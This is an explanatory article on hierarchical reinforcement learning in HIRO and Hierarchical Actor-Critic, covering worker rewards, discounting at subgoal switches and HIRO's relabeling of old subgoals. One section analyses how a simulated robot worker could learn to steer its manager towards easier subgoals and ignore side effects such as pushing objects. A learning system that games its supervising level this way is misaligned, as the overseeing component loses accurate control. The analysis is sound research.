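# Goal-Conditioned Low-Level Policies in HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic

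## How an agent with a manager and a worker learns

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the program into levels that make decisions at different speeds. In one common version, a higher level, called the manager, periodically picks a target, called a subgoal, such as a position a few metres to the left. A lower level, called the worker, chooses the individual movements to get there. Both levels are ordinary neural networks.

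Two algorithms made this arrangement work on simulated robots in the late 2010s. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, which has two levels. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced Hierarchical Actor-Critic, or HAC, which can have more than two. Both algorithms train all their levels at once, and both reward the worker only for reaching the current subgoal, not for success at the overall task. Whether the worker stays within this narrow job when the system around it pursues something larger depends on how the levels learn.

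### Rewards, values and stored experience

At each time step, the agent observes a state *s*. For a simulated robot, the state might list the position of its body and the angle and speed of every joint. The agent takes an action *a*, such as a set of torques on those joints, and the environment returns a reward *r* and a new state *s′*. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in a given state, and learning means changing that rule.

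The quantity to maximise is the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with the later ones shrunk:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. HIRO uses 0.99 at both levels, so a reward 100 decisions later counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 decisions later for less than 1%.

The agent uses a value function to tell good actions from bad ones before the rewards come in. The most important kind here is the Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy.

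One could estimate Q by playing every episode to the end and adding up the rewards. Most methods take a shortcut, bootstrapping, which uses the estimated value of the next state in place of the rewards that haven't arrived yet. The standard example is Q-learning, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods, give as:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

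The maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in the next state, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the step gives a reward of 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 6, and γ is 0.9. The new evidence suggests a value of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and if α is 0.5, the estimate moves halfway there, to 5.7. The learner can make this update before the episode finishes, but each estimate inherits whatever the next one contains. If the value of *s′* includes a distant benefit, the value of *s* soon does too, so the learner looks ahead until something cuts the chain of estimates.

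Experience is slow to collect, so many algorithms store past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and repeatedly learn from random batches of them. Each level of HIRO has a buffer of 200,000 transitions. Because earlier versions of the policy produced the old transitions, this only works with an off-policy method, which can improve a policy using behaviour that another policy generated. On-policy methods need fresh experience from the current policy and usually use far more of it.

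Robot torques vary continuously, so the agent can't score every possible action and take the best. Actor-critic methods instead train two networks, a critic that estimates Q and an actor that outputs an action. Training pushes the critic's Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the actor would choose next, and pushes the actor towards actions that the critic scores highly. HIRO and HAC both train an actor and a critic at each level. HIRO does this with TD3, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm.

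### One policy for many goals

A worker must handle any subgoal the manager sends, and training a separate network for each would be impractical. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) proposed feeding the goal *g* into the value function alongside the state, so that a single network estimates the value of any state for any goal. They reasoned that goals have structure just as states do: two neighbouring spots in a room have similar values as starting points and are about equally hard to reach. In one test, they trained a network on a four-room maze using goals from three of the rooms, and its estimates were good enough to steer an agent to goals in the fourth. The workers in HIRO and HAC are goal-conditioned policies, π(s, g), which take the goal as input in the same way.

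A goal-conditioned agent that is rewarded only for reaching its goal has nothing to learn from early in training, because it almost never succeeds. Hindsight Experience Replay, developed at OpenAI (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017), avoids this problem by changing the goal after the attempt.

In their toy problem, the state is a string of bits, each action flips one bit, and every step earns a reward of −1 until the string matches the goal. Suppose the string starts at 0000 and the goal is 1111. An untrained agent flips the second bit, flips it back, flips the third, flips the first, and runs out of time at 1010. All four steps earned −1, so none looks better than the others. The algorithm then stores the same four steps a second time with the goal changed to 1010. Under the new goal, the last step succeeds and earns 0, so the failed attempt at 1111 becomes an example of how to reach 1010.

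Substituting the goal is valid because the goal affected only the agent's choice of actions, not their outcomes. Flipping the first bit of 0010 gives 1010 whatever the agent was aiming at. The substitution requires off-policy learning, since the agent wasn't pursuing the new goal when it acted. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the problem only up to 13 bits, while the same agent with hindsight solved it up to 50 bits, which allow more than a quadrillion possible strings.

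Replacing the goal or subgoal in a stored experience with another before learning from it is relabeling.

### From feudal managers to HIRO and HAC

The idea of managers and workers goes back to Dayan and Hinton's 1993 paper. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* divided a maze into quarters, then divided each quarter into quarters, and so on, with a manager for every region at every level. A middle-level manager could order the level below to go north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current region, but only the lowest level moved the agent.

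The system followed two principles. Under *reward hiding*, a sub-manager was rewarded for carrying out its order, even a mistaken one, and received nothing for disobeying, even if disobeying achieved its manager's objective. The low levels could therefore become competent before the system had ever found the goal. Under *information hiding*, each level received only as much detail as its own choices required, and had no access to the orders its manager had been given.

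On a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first because it wasted many moves on impossible orders, but it later became faster. When the experimenters moved the goal, the low-level skills for getting around the maze still worked. Dayan and Hinton warned against drawing strong conclusions from the learning curves because they had done little to tune either system.

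A manager has to learn what its orders lead to, but this changes while its workers are still learning. The order "go east" may end at a wall early in training and in the next room later. This problem, called non-stationarity between levels, arises in HIRO and HAC as well as in earlier work. "Feudal Reinforcement Learning" (1993) dealt with it by letting a manager learn from a move only if the levels below had done what it ordered. HIRO and HAC keep the moves where the worker didn't carry out the order, and each relabels them by its own rule so that the manager can still learn from them.

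Both newer systems keep reward hiding, at least for the worker, but mostly drop information hiding. In HIRO, the worker observes the same state as the manager, and Hierarchical Actor-Critic also gives every level the full state. A worker in these systems may well have information about the wider task, but it receives no reward for acting on it.

The first version of HAC dates from 2017 and the final one from 2019, and Levy and colleagues describe HIRO as developed simultaneously and independently. HIRO's paper cites the 2017 version as the only other recent off-policy hierarchical method its researchers knew of, and criticises it for ignoring the non-stationarity. The final version of HAC focuses on that problem. The systems also differ in how long a subgoal stays in force, a period called a segment. A segment lasts a fixed number of steps, *c*, in HIRO, while in HAC it ends when the worker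 reaches the subgoal or uses up *H* attempts.

In a separate tradition, the manager chooses which of several *options* to run next. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a policy together with a set of states in which it may start and a condition for when it stops. In their example of opening a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The option may start only where there is a door, and it stops once the door is open.

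Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the two designs directly. With options, the manager chose one of *m* separate sub-policies, while with subgoals it sent a continuous-valued target to a single worker. They trained each option on the task reward, which the environment gives for the overall task, but trained the goal-conditioned worker only on its distance to the subgoal.

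Klissarov and colleagues point out that one can treat a subgoal as the label of an option, and that the definition of an option doesn't specify what reward should train it, so this isn't a difference in kind. But what a low-level component has an incentive to do depends much more on its training reward than on whether we use the term "subgoal" or "option".

### An episode of Ant Push

HIRO's test problems all use a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", whose actions are torques on its joints. In Ant Gather, it collects randomly scattered apples (+1 each) and avoids randomly scattered bombs (−1 each). In Ant Maze, it must get through a U-shaped corridor whose end is 16 units from the start in a straight line, but about three times as far along the corridor. In Ant Fall, the ant starts on a raised platform, separated from the target by a chasm that it can cross only by pushing a nearby block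 into the gap and walking over it. In Ant Maze, Ant Fall and Ant Push, the task reward at every step is minus the distance to the target, and an episode lasts 500 steps.

Ant Push looks the simplest. The ant starts at (0, 0), and the target is straight ahead at (0, 19). A movable block 8 units wide sits between them at (0, 8), and immovable blocks surround the open cells.

At first, the reward rises from −19 as the ant walks straight ahead, pushing the block in front of it. Then the block slides into the last open cell, at (0, 16), which contains the target, and jams against the wall behind. The maze's geometry leaves the ant stuck at least 7 units from the target, and success requires finishing within 5.

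On the route that works, the ant first walks left to (−8, 0), which increases its distance to the target to 20.6 and makes the reward worse than at the start. It then goes forward to (−8, 8), beside the block, and walks right, pushing the block out of the central column into an empty cell on the far side. This clears the way ahead, and the ant turns and walks to the target.

In HIRO, the manager observes the state and issues a subgoal, a desired change in the position of the ant's body and limbs, with the horizontal part limited to 10 units in each direction. For the next *c* steps, the worker chooses torques and receives more reward the closer it gets to the requested pose. The manager then switches to a new subgoal. With *c* at 10, as in Nachum and colleagues' 2019 experiments, an episode can include 50 subgoals. A sequence of subgoals pointing left, forward, right and then forward again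 solves the task.

Only the manager learns from the distance to the target, so it must discover that an early step backwards can help, while the worker needs to know how to walk. In the 2018 experiments, the best HIRO policies found within 10 million steps reached the target in 92% of test episodes, averaged over ten training runs. A single policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

The subgoals describe only the ant's own body, not the block. When the manager sets a subgoal at a position that the block occupies, the worker pushes the block aside to get there. The task required this push, but the worker's reward would have been the same if the object had been fragile.

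Calling such a worker "bounded" could mean three things. It is bounded in reward if its reward depends only on the current subgoal. It is bounded in horizon if its value estimates exclude anything that depends on later subgoals, and bounded in effect if it changes little in the world beyond what the subgoal requires. HIRO and HAC are designed to bound the worker's reward. Does this also bound its horizon or its effects?

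## What the worker is rewarded for and how far ahead it looks

HIRO and HAC both calculate the worker's reward using only the current subgoal and the state the worker reaches. They differ in the reward formula and in what the worker's value estimates include after a segment ends. The second difference determines whether the worker accounts for rewards beyond the current segment.

### HIRO rewards closeness

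In HIRO, a subgoal *g* is a requested change in the state, so a worker in state *s* has the target *s* + *g*. If its next action leads to state *s′*, its reward is minus the distance still to go:

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

The double bars mean straight-line distance. The highest possible reward is 0, which the worker earns by matching the target exactly.

A subgoal expressed as a change has to shrink as the ant moves, or the target would move along with it. At every step within a segment, HIRO therefore updates the subgoal with a fixed rule, the goal transition function:

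h(s, g, s′) = s + g − s′

Suppose the ant starts at (0, 0) with the subgoal (−5, 4), considering only horizontal position. After one step (much longer than the simulated ant can take), it is at (−1, 1). It still has (−4, 3) to go, a distance of 5, so its reward is −5. The rule makes (−4, 3) the new subgoal, which keeps the target at (−5, 4). If the subgoal had remained (−5, 4), the target would have moved to (−6, 5). With the new subgoal, if the next step takes the ant to (−2, 2), the reward is −3.6.

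The released code for HIRO, which the TensorFlow project hosts, handles part of the subgoal differently. The function in *research/efficient-hrl/context/context_transition_functions.py* (2018) applies the rule only to the first few components, two by default, and copies the others unchanged. That suits components that specify a desired limb angle rather than a change in angle.

The worker receives this reward at every step of the segment, so it does best by approaching the goal quickly and then staying close to it. Each simulated step lasts 0.1 seconds, so a ten-step segment lasts one second.

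Nachum and colleagues also tried two rewards borrowed from FeUdal Networks, a 2017 system with a manager and a worker. The first was for moving in the requested direction, and it cut the success rate from 92% to 6% in Ant Push and from 99% to 16% in Ant Maze. The second was for closeness to the subgoal in a learned representation of the state, and success fell to zero on both tasks. The original code for FeUdal Networks wasn't available, so these experiments tested modified versions of HIRO and not FeUdal Networks itself. Nachum and colleagues think raw positions work better because they give the worker useful feedback before it can reach any subgoal and before the manager has learned anything.

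An ant rewarded for direction can keep gaining reward by walking past the target, while a reward for closeness is highest at the target.

HIRO's subgoals cover the position and orientation of the ant's torso and the angles of its joints. The distance weights all of these equally, but horizontal position dominates it until the ant is close. The manager can request a move of up to 10 units horizontally but only 0.5 vertically. If an ant is 5 units away horizontally and has one joint wrong by 0.5, its distance is 5.02, so correcting the joint would barely reduce it.

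The subgoal leaves out everything else. The ant observes its own velocity, but the manager can't specify a velocity or how hard to push a block. The reward doesn't include the worker's action, so the worker isn't penalized for large torques. Two routes that keep the ant equally far from the target at each step get the same reward, even if one goes through an obstacle and the other around it.

### HAC rewards arrival

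In HAC, a subgoal is a state rather than a change in state. The worker gets a reward of −1 for each step on which it fails to reach the subgoal and 0 for the step on which it succeeds. Levy and colleagues set by hand how close the worker must get to count as reaching it. The ant's state includes its joint velocities, so a subgoal can specify how fast the body should be moving.

If the worker succeeds on its fourth attempt, its rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, for a return of −3 ignoring discounting. Succeeding on the second attempt would give a return of −1. The reward so favours the fastest route and, like HIRO's, doesn't penalise anything the worker does along the way.

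HAC also sets the discount factor γ to 0 in the critic's target when the worker reaches its subgoal, so the value estimate excludes everything that happens afterwards. The worker is therefore not penalized for arriving off balance, unless the subgoal is precise enough to rule out off-balance states.

If the attempts run out first, γ keeps its usual value. The critic's target for the last failed attempt is then

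−1 + γQ(s′, g, π(s′, g))

with the same *g* as before. The critic estimates the cost of carrying on towards the missed subgoal, although the manager is about to replace it. Setting γ to 0 here too would throw away useful information. Every failed segment would cost *H* in total, whether the worker ended one step short or on the other side of the room.

Levy and colleagues restrict this estimate, which is the critic's output, to the range from −*H* to 0. They set *H* to 10 for agents with three levels and usually to between 20 and 30 for agents with two. With *H* at 20, a worker 30 steps from its subgoal and a worker 60 steps away both get an estimate of about −20. Levy and colleagues argue that the critic doesn't need precise values for states so far from the goal.

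Each transition in HAC's replay buffer stores only one goal, so the worker's value estimate cannot account for the manager's next subgoal. The current subgoal therefore limits how far ahead the worker looks as well as what it is rewarded for.

### Three senses of "bounded"

With the formulas, we can define the three senses of "bounded" more exactly. A worker is bounded in reward if we can calculate its reward for a step from the current subgoal and the states before and after that step alone. It is bounded in horizon if changing how the manager chooses later subgoals would not change the worker's value estimates for the current one. It is bounded in effect if it changes little beyond what the subgoal requires, which is a matter of degree.

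A worker can be bounded in any one of these senses and neither of the others. Imagine an ant in a room with a glass vase:

- The ant receives HIRO's reward, but its value estimates run on through all the later subgoals. It is bounded only in reward. It gains by ending each segment wherever the next one will be easy, and breaking the vase costs it nothing.
- The ant earns +1 for every apple it collects, as in Ant Gather, and its value estimates stop at the end of each segment. It is bounded only in horizon. It never plans more than a second ahead, but it works directly for the task reward and will knock over the vase to get at an apple.
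- The ant learns from the task reward over the whole episode, but someone has taken the vase away and locked the door. It is bounded only in effect, because there is nothing left to damage.

In the last example, the limit comes from the environment rather than training. The agent's body can also impose a limit. The ant in HIRO's experiments has a fifth of the standard ant's torque range, but can still push blocks.

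Limiting the worker's reward and horizon doesn't limit its effect on the environment, since neither limit gives it a reason to leave the blocks alone. In Ant Fall, the effect even outlasts the subgoal. Because the ant can only push, it can't lift the block back out of the chasm, and the block stays there for the rest of the episode.

### What the critic learns at a subgoal switch

HIRO's worker is bounded in reward. Whether it is bounded in horizon depends on a single entry in its replay buffer. The worker's critic learns to match

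r + γQ(s′, g′, π(s′, g′))

where *g′* is the subgoal at the next step. If a segment lasts ten steps, then for the first nine of them *g′* is just the old subgoal, updated by *h*. On the tenth, it could be the old subgoal updated once more, or it could be the new subgoal that the manager has just chosen.

The HIRO paper gives conflicting descriptions of which subgoal the worker's value update uses for the next step when a new segment begins. Nachum and colleagues write that the worker stores *h*(s, g, s′) with each transition, so the old subgoal persists. But their value-update formula uses the subgoal in force at the next step, which they define as the manager's new choice whenever a segment begins.

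For their 2019 experiments, Nachum and colleagues modified the released HIRO code. In the transitions used to train the worker, they replaced the next subgoal with the current one, so that the worker learned "as if the high-level goal is never changed". The standard code probably stored the new subgoal when the subgoal switched, because otherwise the replacement would have made no difference there.

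They made the change because they planned to vary the length of a segment and worried that the frequency of new subgoals in the stored experience would affect how well the worker learned. Incentives played no part in the decision. With the other settings at their defaults, they found that the change had a negligible effect on performance.

(If they copied the subgoal literally, they did more than this. The 2019 subgoals are positions relative to the ant, so an unchanged subgoal moves the target along with it, as in the example above. The stated purpose fits better with a target that stays where it is.)

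The code in TensorFlow's *research/efficient-hrl/agent.py* (2018) calculates the worker's reward using the old subgoal before moving on to the next, so the worker never loses reward for missing a subgoal it hadn't yet received. The only uncertainty is about the value of the next state, which makes up most of the worker's estimate.

### What a worker gains if later subgoals count

Suppose the buffer stores the new subgoal. HIRO's discount factor is 0.99, so the weights on all future rewards add up to 100. The first ten weights add up to

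1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ = 9.56

At the start of a segment, the current subgoal therefore carries only 9.6% of the total weight. Later subgoals carry the other 90.4%.

For example, the ant could finish the segment half a unit to the left or right of its target, and both would be equally good for the current subgoal. If it finishes on the left, the manager next chooses an easy subgoal, for which the worker's reward is −1 per step. If it finishes on the right, the manager chooses a harder one, for which the reward is −3 per step. Everything after that is the same in both cases.

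If the ant ends the current segment on the left, the reward in the next segment is higher by 2 per step. Discounted to the start of the next segment, the total gain is 2 × 9.56 = 19.1. Discounted to the start of the current segment, ten steps earlier, it is 19.1 × 0.99¹⁰ = 17.3.

That is a large amount compared with the reward at stake in the current segment. Being 1.8 units further from the target at every step of the segment would also lower the worker's total reward by about 17.3. If the worker had to stay that far off target to get the easy subgoal, its total reward would be about the same either way, and if a smaller distance were enough, its total would be higher. The worker could therefore learn to stay away from its current subgoal, even though every reward it receives is for being close to the current one.

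The critic would learn this by bootstrapping. On the tenth step, its target includes the value of the next state under the new subgoal, which is 19.1 higher for the left-hand ending. Later updates carry that difference back to the ninth step, then the eighth, and so on to the start.

In HIRO's navigation tasks, the agent observes the current time step, which helps the critic predict when the subgoal will change. The agent also observes the location of the final target, which helps the critic predict the manager's next subgoal. But later subgoals would affect the critic's value estimate even without the time step. One transition in ten would still contain a new subgoal, and the current subgoal would carry about 9.2% of the weight.

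The worker can benefit in two ways. It might prepare for the next subgoal, for example by ending the segment facing the direction the manager usually sends it. Or it might influence the manager's choice of subgoal by ending in a state where the manager tends to set an easy one. Preparation will normally help with the task, but influence might not, since the easiest subgoal for the worker needn't be a useful one. The value update treats both the same way, because both raise the estimated value of the state at the switch.

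If the old subgoal persists, the difference of 17.3 disappears, assuming the old target is equally easy to approach from either side. Both endings are equally far from that target, and the critic continues from each with the same target. The manager's next choice doesn't affect the calculation, so a worker trained this way has a bounded horizon.

The worker still learns to look beyond its segment, however. The critic gives 90.4% of the weight to steps after the segment ends, and it values those steps as if the old subgoal still applied. Suppose the target is behind an obstacle. The ant can go straight to a spot 2 units away and get stuck there, or take a detour that keeps it 5 units away for ten steps and then brings it to the target. Over the ten steps of the actual segment, the total discounted penalty is 19.1 for the direct route and 47.8 for the detour. If the subgoal lasted forever,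 the penalty would be 200 for the direct route and still only 47.8 for the detour. The worker therefore learns to take the detour, but the manager replaces the subgoal just as the ant is about to reach the target.

A designer could instead end the estimate when the segment ends, as HAC does when the worker succeeds. The worker would then take the direct route. The critic would need the number of remaining steps as an input, since being 5 units away leads to a much larger total penalty with nine steps left than with one. The TensorFlow-hosted library includes an optional function that attaches a countdown to the subgoal and requests a new subgoal when the countdown reaches zero.

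| What the critic counts after the tenth step | Advantage of the left-hand ending | Route past the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's new subgoals | 17.3 | Depends on what the manager asks for next |
| The old subgoal, indefinitely | 0 | Detour |
| Nothing | 0 | Direct |

### Why unchanged performance leaves the question open

In the 2019 result, removing new subgoals from the worker's training made almost no difference. The workers may never have learned to influence the manager, which would be good news.

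That may be true, but the result is weak evidence for it. Performance here means task success, which can stay the same even if the worker's behaviour changes a lot. An ant in Ant Push only has to finish within 5 units of the target. If the worker had led the manager to choose easier subgoals and the ant had still arrived in time, the success rate would be the same.

The manager can also adapt to the worker's errors, because it learns from what actually happens after each subgoal. If the worker consistently stops to the left of its subgoal, the manager can learn to set subgoals further to the right. The system would then perform well even though the worker misses the subgoals it is given.

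The effects of preparation and influence might also cancel out. Training on new subgoals could help performance by teaching the worker to set up its next move, and hurt it by teaching the worker to act in ways that get it easier subgoals. If the two effects were about equal, removing both would barely change performance. A large change wouldn't have demonstrated influence either, because a loss of preparation could explain it.

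The incentive may also have existed without the workers ever learning to act on it. A worker can exploit patterns in the manager's behavior only if they stay stable for long enough, and in HIRO the manager is learning at the same time. The critic would have to detect a pattern that depends on two networks that keep changing. If this was the obstacle, the incentive could start to affect the workers' behavior with longer training or a manager that has finished learning.

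To test directly whether later subgoals affect the worker, one could train workers under two managers that choose the next subgoal differently, put both workers in the same state with the same current subgoal, and compare where they end the segment. A systematic difference would show an effect, but the worker could be either influencing which subgoal comes next or preparing for it. To separate the two, one could train again with the next subgoal fixed in advance, so the worker cannot change it. Any remaining difference would be due to preparation.

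Nachum and colleagues had no reason to run such a test, since they wanted to know why hierarchy improves performance. The maintainers of the released code also judge changes by performance. In their guide, *add training code*, they mention that they left out a follow-up paper's changes to the worker's discounting and rewards, and that this shouldn't change performance significantly. Discounting determines how far ahead the worker looks, but the maintainers had no need to treat it as more than a tuning choice.

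### The cost of looking no further than the current subgoal

More recent work suggests that bounding the worker's horizon can have serious drawbacks. In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) study simulated robots doing long household jobs such as loading a dishwasher. They divide each job into subgoals, some of which the robot must complete before others. In their version of the standard approach, for which they cite HIRO and HAC among others, the critic's target uses the same subgoal before and after each step, so the robot learns nothing about the next one.

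They argue that this makes the robot myopic, because later steps can depend on how it completes the current one. Suppose the first subgoal is to pick up a pan and the second is to put it in the sink. Grabbing the pan by the rim might be the quickest way to pick it up, but that grip could make it impossible to put the pan in the sink. A robot that looks no further than the current subgoal has no reason to grab the handle instead.

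Their own method trains a critic to estimate the value of every subgoal at once, then trains the robot's policy to maximise a weighted sum of those values. The policy doesn't take the current subgoal as an input. The method makes several changes at the same time, so they also tested versions with only some of them.

The most relevant versions kept a policy that takes the current subgoal as input, like the workers in HIRO and HAC, and gave it the improved critic. On a task that involves leaving a pan to soak, a policy that maximised only the value of the current subgoal did about as well as the standard approach. When the policy also counted the values of later subgoals, its success rate came close to the full method's, which was nearly double the best competing result. On the dishwasher task, only the versions that counted later subgoals learned to succeed reliably.

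The benefit was concentrated in the longest tasks. Saxena and colleagues found that, with their strongest learning algorithm, the standard approach performed about as well as theirs on one set of medium-length tasks. Results were also similar on a separate long-horizon puzzle. This may help explain why the 2019 change to HIRO made so little difference. When the subgoals are horizontal positions, a slightly awkward pose at the end of a segment is easy to correct a second later, whereas a bad grip on a pan can ruin the rest of the task.

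Saxena and colleagues set the subgoals of each job in advance, along with any order they must follow. The robot can't swap them for easier ones, so looking ahead helps by preparing it for later subgoals. HIRO's manager instead chooses each new subgoal based on the state the worker has just produced, so a worker trained to look ahead would be rewarded for influencing which subgoal comes next as well as for preparing for it.

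## HIRO's correction for a changing worker

HIRO's manager learns from records of what happened after each subgoal it set, but the worker changes, and this non-stationarity between levels makes the records out of date. HIRO corrects for this by replacing the subgoals in old records with ones that fit the current worker.

### Why old records mislead the manager

The manager's actions are subgoals, and the worker's are sets of torques. Each record of the manager's experience contains the state at the start of a segment, the subgoal, the total task reward during the segment and the state at the end. A set of torques has the same physical effect throughout training, so the worker's old experience stays accurate. But the effect of a subgoal depends on the worker that carries it out, so the manager's old experience becomes inaccurate as the worker changes.

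Suppose the worker moves along a line and a segment lasts two steps. Early in training, the worker covers a quarter of the remaining distance at each step. If the manager sets a subgoal 4 units ahead, the worker moves 1 unit, which leaves 3, and then moves 0.75, ending the segment at 1.75. Later, the worker covers half of the remaining distance at each step, so the same subgoal would produce moves of 2 and 1 and take it to 3.

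A manager that learned from the old records without correcting them would set its subgoals too far away. To get the early worker to a point 3 units ahead, it had to set a subgoal of about 6.9. Given that same subgoal, the later worker would go to 5.1.

In HIRO, the manager's buffer holds 200,000 segments of ten steps each, so its oldest records go back 2 million steps, a fifth of a full training run. The worker trains after each of those steps.

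*SHIRO* (Watanabe, Strong and Eldar, 2022) limits how much a change in the worker can affect where a segment ends. If the new worker acts differently from the old one with probability at most ε at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in a segment of *c* steps is at most εc. The probabilities of the possible end states then shift by at most 2εc in total. For ten steps, this limit is 0.2 when ε is 0.01. When ε is 0.1, the limit is 2, which is the largest shift possible, so it rules nothing out.

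Watanabe and colleagues also measured how much the worker changed at each update, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It was generally below 1, which they considered small enough. But the inequality they use to relate the KL divergence to ε guarantees an ε below 0.1 only when the KL divergence is below 0.02. A value below 1 therefore doesn't establish that the worker changes slowly enough for the manager to keep up, though it may well do so. A buffer that goes back 2 million steps also contains data from many successive workers, whose differences can add up.

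### Finding a subgoal that fits the old actions

Only the subgoal in an old record is out of date. The worker did take the recorded actions, and they did earn the recorded task reward, so HIRO keeps the states, actions and rewards. It replaces the subgoal with the one under which the current worker would most likely have taken those actions.

The actions are enough because the subgoal doesn't affect the physics. The probability of a segment is the product of the probability that the worker chooses each action and the probability that each action leads to the next state. The next-state probabilities are the same for every subgoal, so the subgoal that makes the actions most likely also makes the whole segment most likely.

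During training, HIRO adds random noise to the worker's actions, so they follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on the output of the worker's policy π. Taking the logarithm turns the product of bell curves into a sum of squares. For a candidate subgoal *g̃*, the score is

−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − π(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

plus a constant that is the same for every candidate. Here *aᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the recorded action and state at step *i*, and *g̃ᵢ* is the candidate after the goal transition function *h* has subtracted the distance covered so far. The best candidate is the one with the smallest total squared error.

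In the example, the recorded moves are 1 (from position 0) and 0.75 (from position 1), and the current worker covers half of the remaining distance at each step:

| Candidate subgoal | Current worker's moves from the recorded positions | Total squared error | Where the current worker would actually end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the original) | 2 and 1.5 | 1.56 | 3 |
| 1.75 (the distance covered) | 0.875 and 0.375 | 0.156 | 1.31 |
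| 2.25 | 1.125 and 0.625 | 0.031 | 1.69 |

A subgoal of 2.25 has the lowest error, but it doesn't fit perfectly. The current worker would make the first recorded move with a subgoal of 2 and the second with a subgoal of 2.5, so the best single label is halfway between those two subgoals.

After relabeling, the manager learns that a subgoal of 2.25 leads to 1.75. The current worker would reach 1.69, so the record is nearly right. If HIRO used the distance covered as the new label, as HAC does, the manager would learn that a subgoal of 1.75 leads to 1.75, when the current worker would stop at 1.31.

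HIRO scores ten candidate subgoals, since it can't score every possible one. One is the original subgoal, one is the displacement the worker achieved, and the other eight are random samples from a Gaussian centred on that displacement. The Gaussian's standard deviation is a quarter of the permitted range, or 5 units for the ant's horizontal position. HIRO clips any sample that falls outside the range.

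This is a coarse search. In the example, a sample would have to land between 1.75 and 2.75 to beat the distance covered. With a standard deviation of 5, there is only about a 48% chance that at least one of the eight will. A sample also has to fit every component of the subgoal, so good samples are probably rarer when a subgoal specifies limb angles as well as a position.

### Why the correction is still biased

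Nachum and colleagues tried several other corrections in preliminary experiments, and none worked as well. One of them, importance weighting, has the best theoretical justification. It keeps the old subgoal but multiplies the manager's target value by a weight:

w = Π [ probability of aᵢ under the current worker ÷ probability of aᵢ under the old worker ]

Averaged over enough data, this weighting gives the right answer. But the weight is a product over the whole segment. If the current worker is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions, the weight is 1,024, and if it is half as likely, about 0.001. A few records can then dominate the manager's learning, and Nachum and colleagues found that the estimates varied too much to be useful.

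They also considered looking for a new subgoal that would bring this weight as close as possible to 1, so that the record would need no weighting. Such a subgoal may not exist.

Another option was to learn a model that predicts where the current worker ends up for each subgoal. The predicted end state could then replace the recorded one, or the model could be used to find a subgoal that leads to the recorded end state. But learning such a model is often as difficult as learning to predict the whole environment. Nachum and colleagues tried assuming that the worker roughly reaches its subgoals instead of learning the model, but this did no better than their own method.

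A variant of HIRO that borrowed ideas from FeUdal Networks used a similar shortcut. Its new label was a random sample close to the achieved displacement, with no check against the current worker's actions. This variant succeeded in 56% of test episodes on Ant Push, 1% on Ant Fall and none on Ant Maze. The full method almost always solved Ant Maze, so the check seems to matter a lot.

HIRO's correction is nevertheless biased, so its errors would not average out with more data. There may be no subgoal that makes the current worker repeat the recorded actions, and if there is one, it may not be among the ten candidates. HIRO also scores the current worker in states the old worker visited, which the current worker might never reach. Because HIRO chooses the label after the outcome is known, it can attribute the effects of random noise to the subgoal.

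On Ant Gather, HIRO did worse than a version with a pre-trained, frozen worker, which needs no correction. Nachum and colleagues concluded that a better correction could bring significant gains.

### The 2018 results

Nachum and colleagues' best policies succeeded in 99% of test episodes on Ant Maze, 92% on Ant Push and 66% on Ant Fall, and scored 3.02 on Ant Gather. These figures are averages over ten training runs.

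The closest competitors were SNN4HRL, which trains a set of movement skills in advance, and VIME, which encourages exploration. They scored 1.92 and 1.42 on Ant Gather, and neither succeeded in more than 2% of episodes on the other tasks.

(The results table gives a margin for each figure and describes it as a standard error. That can't be right for all of them. Ten success rates between 0 and 1 can't have a standard error above 0.17, and one of the margins is 0.39. They are probably standard deviations, which would make the averages more precise than the table suggests.)

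To test the correction, Nachum and colleagues trained the same system on the old records without relabeling them. This version often did quite well, but the full version had a significant advantage on Ant Push and Ant Fall. The size of the effect is hard to state exactly because they published the results only as learning curves.

The difference between tasks is likely due in part to the fact that mistakes on Ant Push and Ant Fall can be permanent. If the manager misjudges how far the worker will go in a maze, it can correct the error with its next subgoal, but the same mistake near a movable block may lead the worker to push the block somewhere it can't be retrieved.

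### Attempts to improve the correction

HIRO's method is still used. For example, *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) uses it to train the higher-level policy of a robot that navigates mazes. Other researchers have tried to make the new labels more accurate.

HIRO scores the current worker in the states the old worker reached. In the example, a worker with the subgoal 2.25 would be at 1.125 after the first step, but HIRO scores its second move from position 1. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a system called GCMR, which trains a set of networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. GCMR then lets the current worker act in the predicted states and compares its actions with the recorded ones.

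Prediction errors build up over a segment, so GCMR blends predicted and recorded states, giving the predictions more weight at later steps. The blend changes slowly, and even the last state GCMR scores in a ten-step segment would be about two-thirds recorded. Wang and colleagues also added "soft relabeling", which shifts the old subgoal towards the new label by a set amount instead of replacing it.

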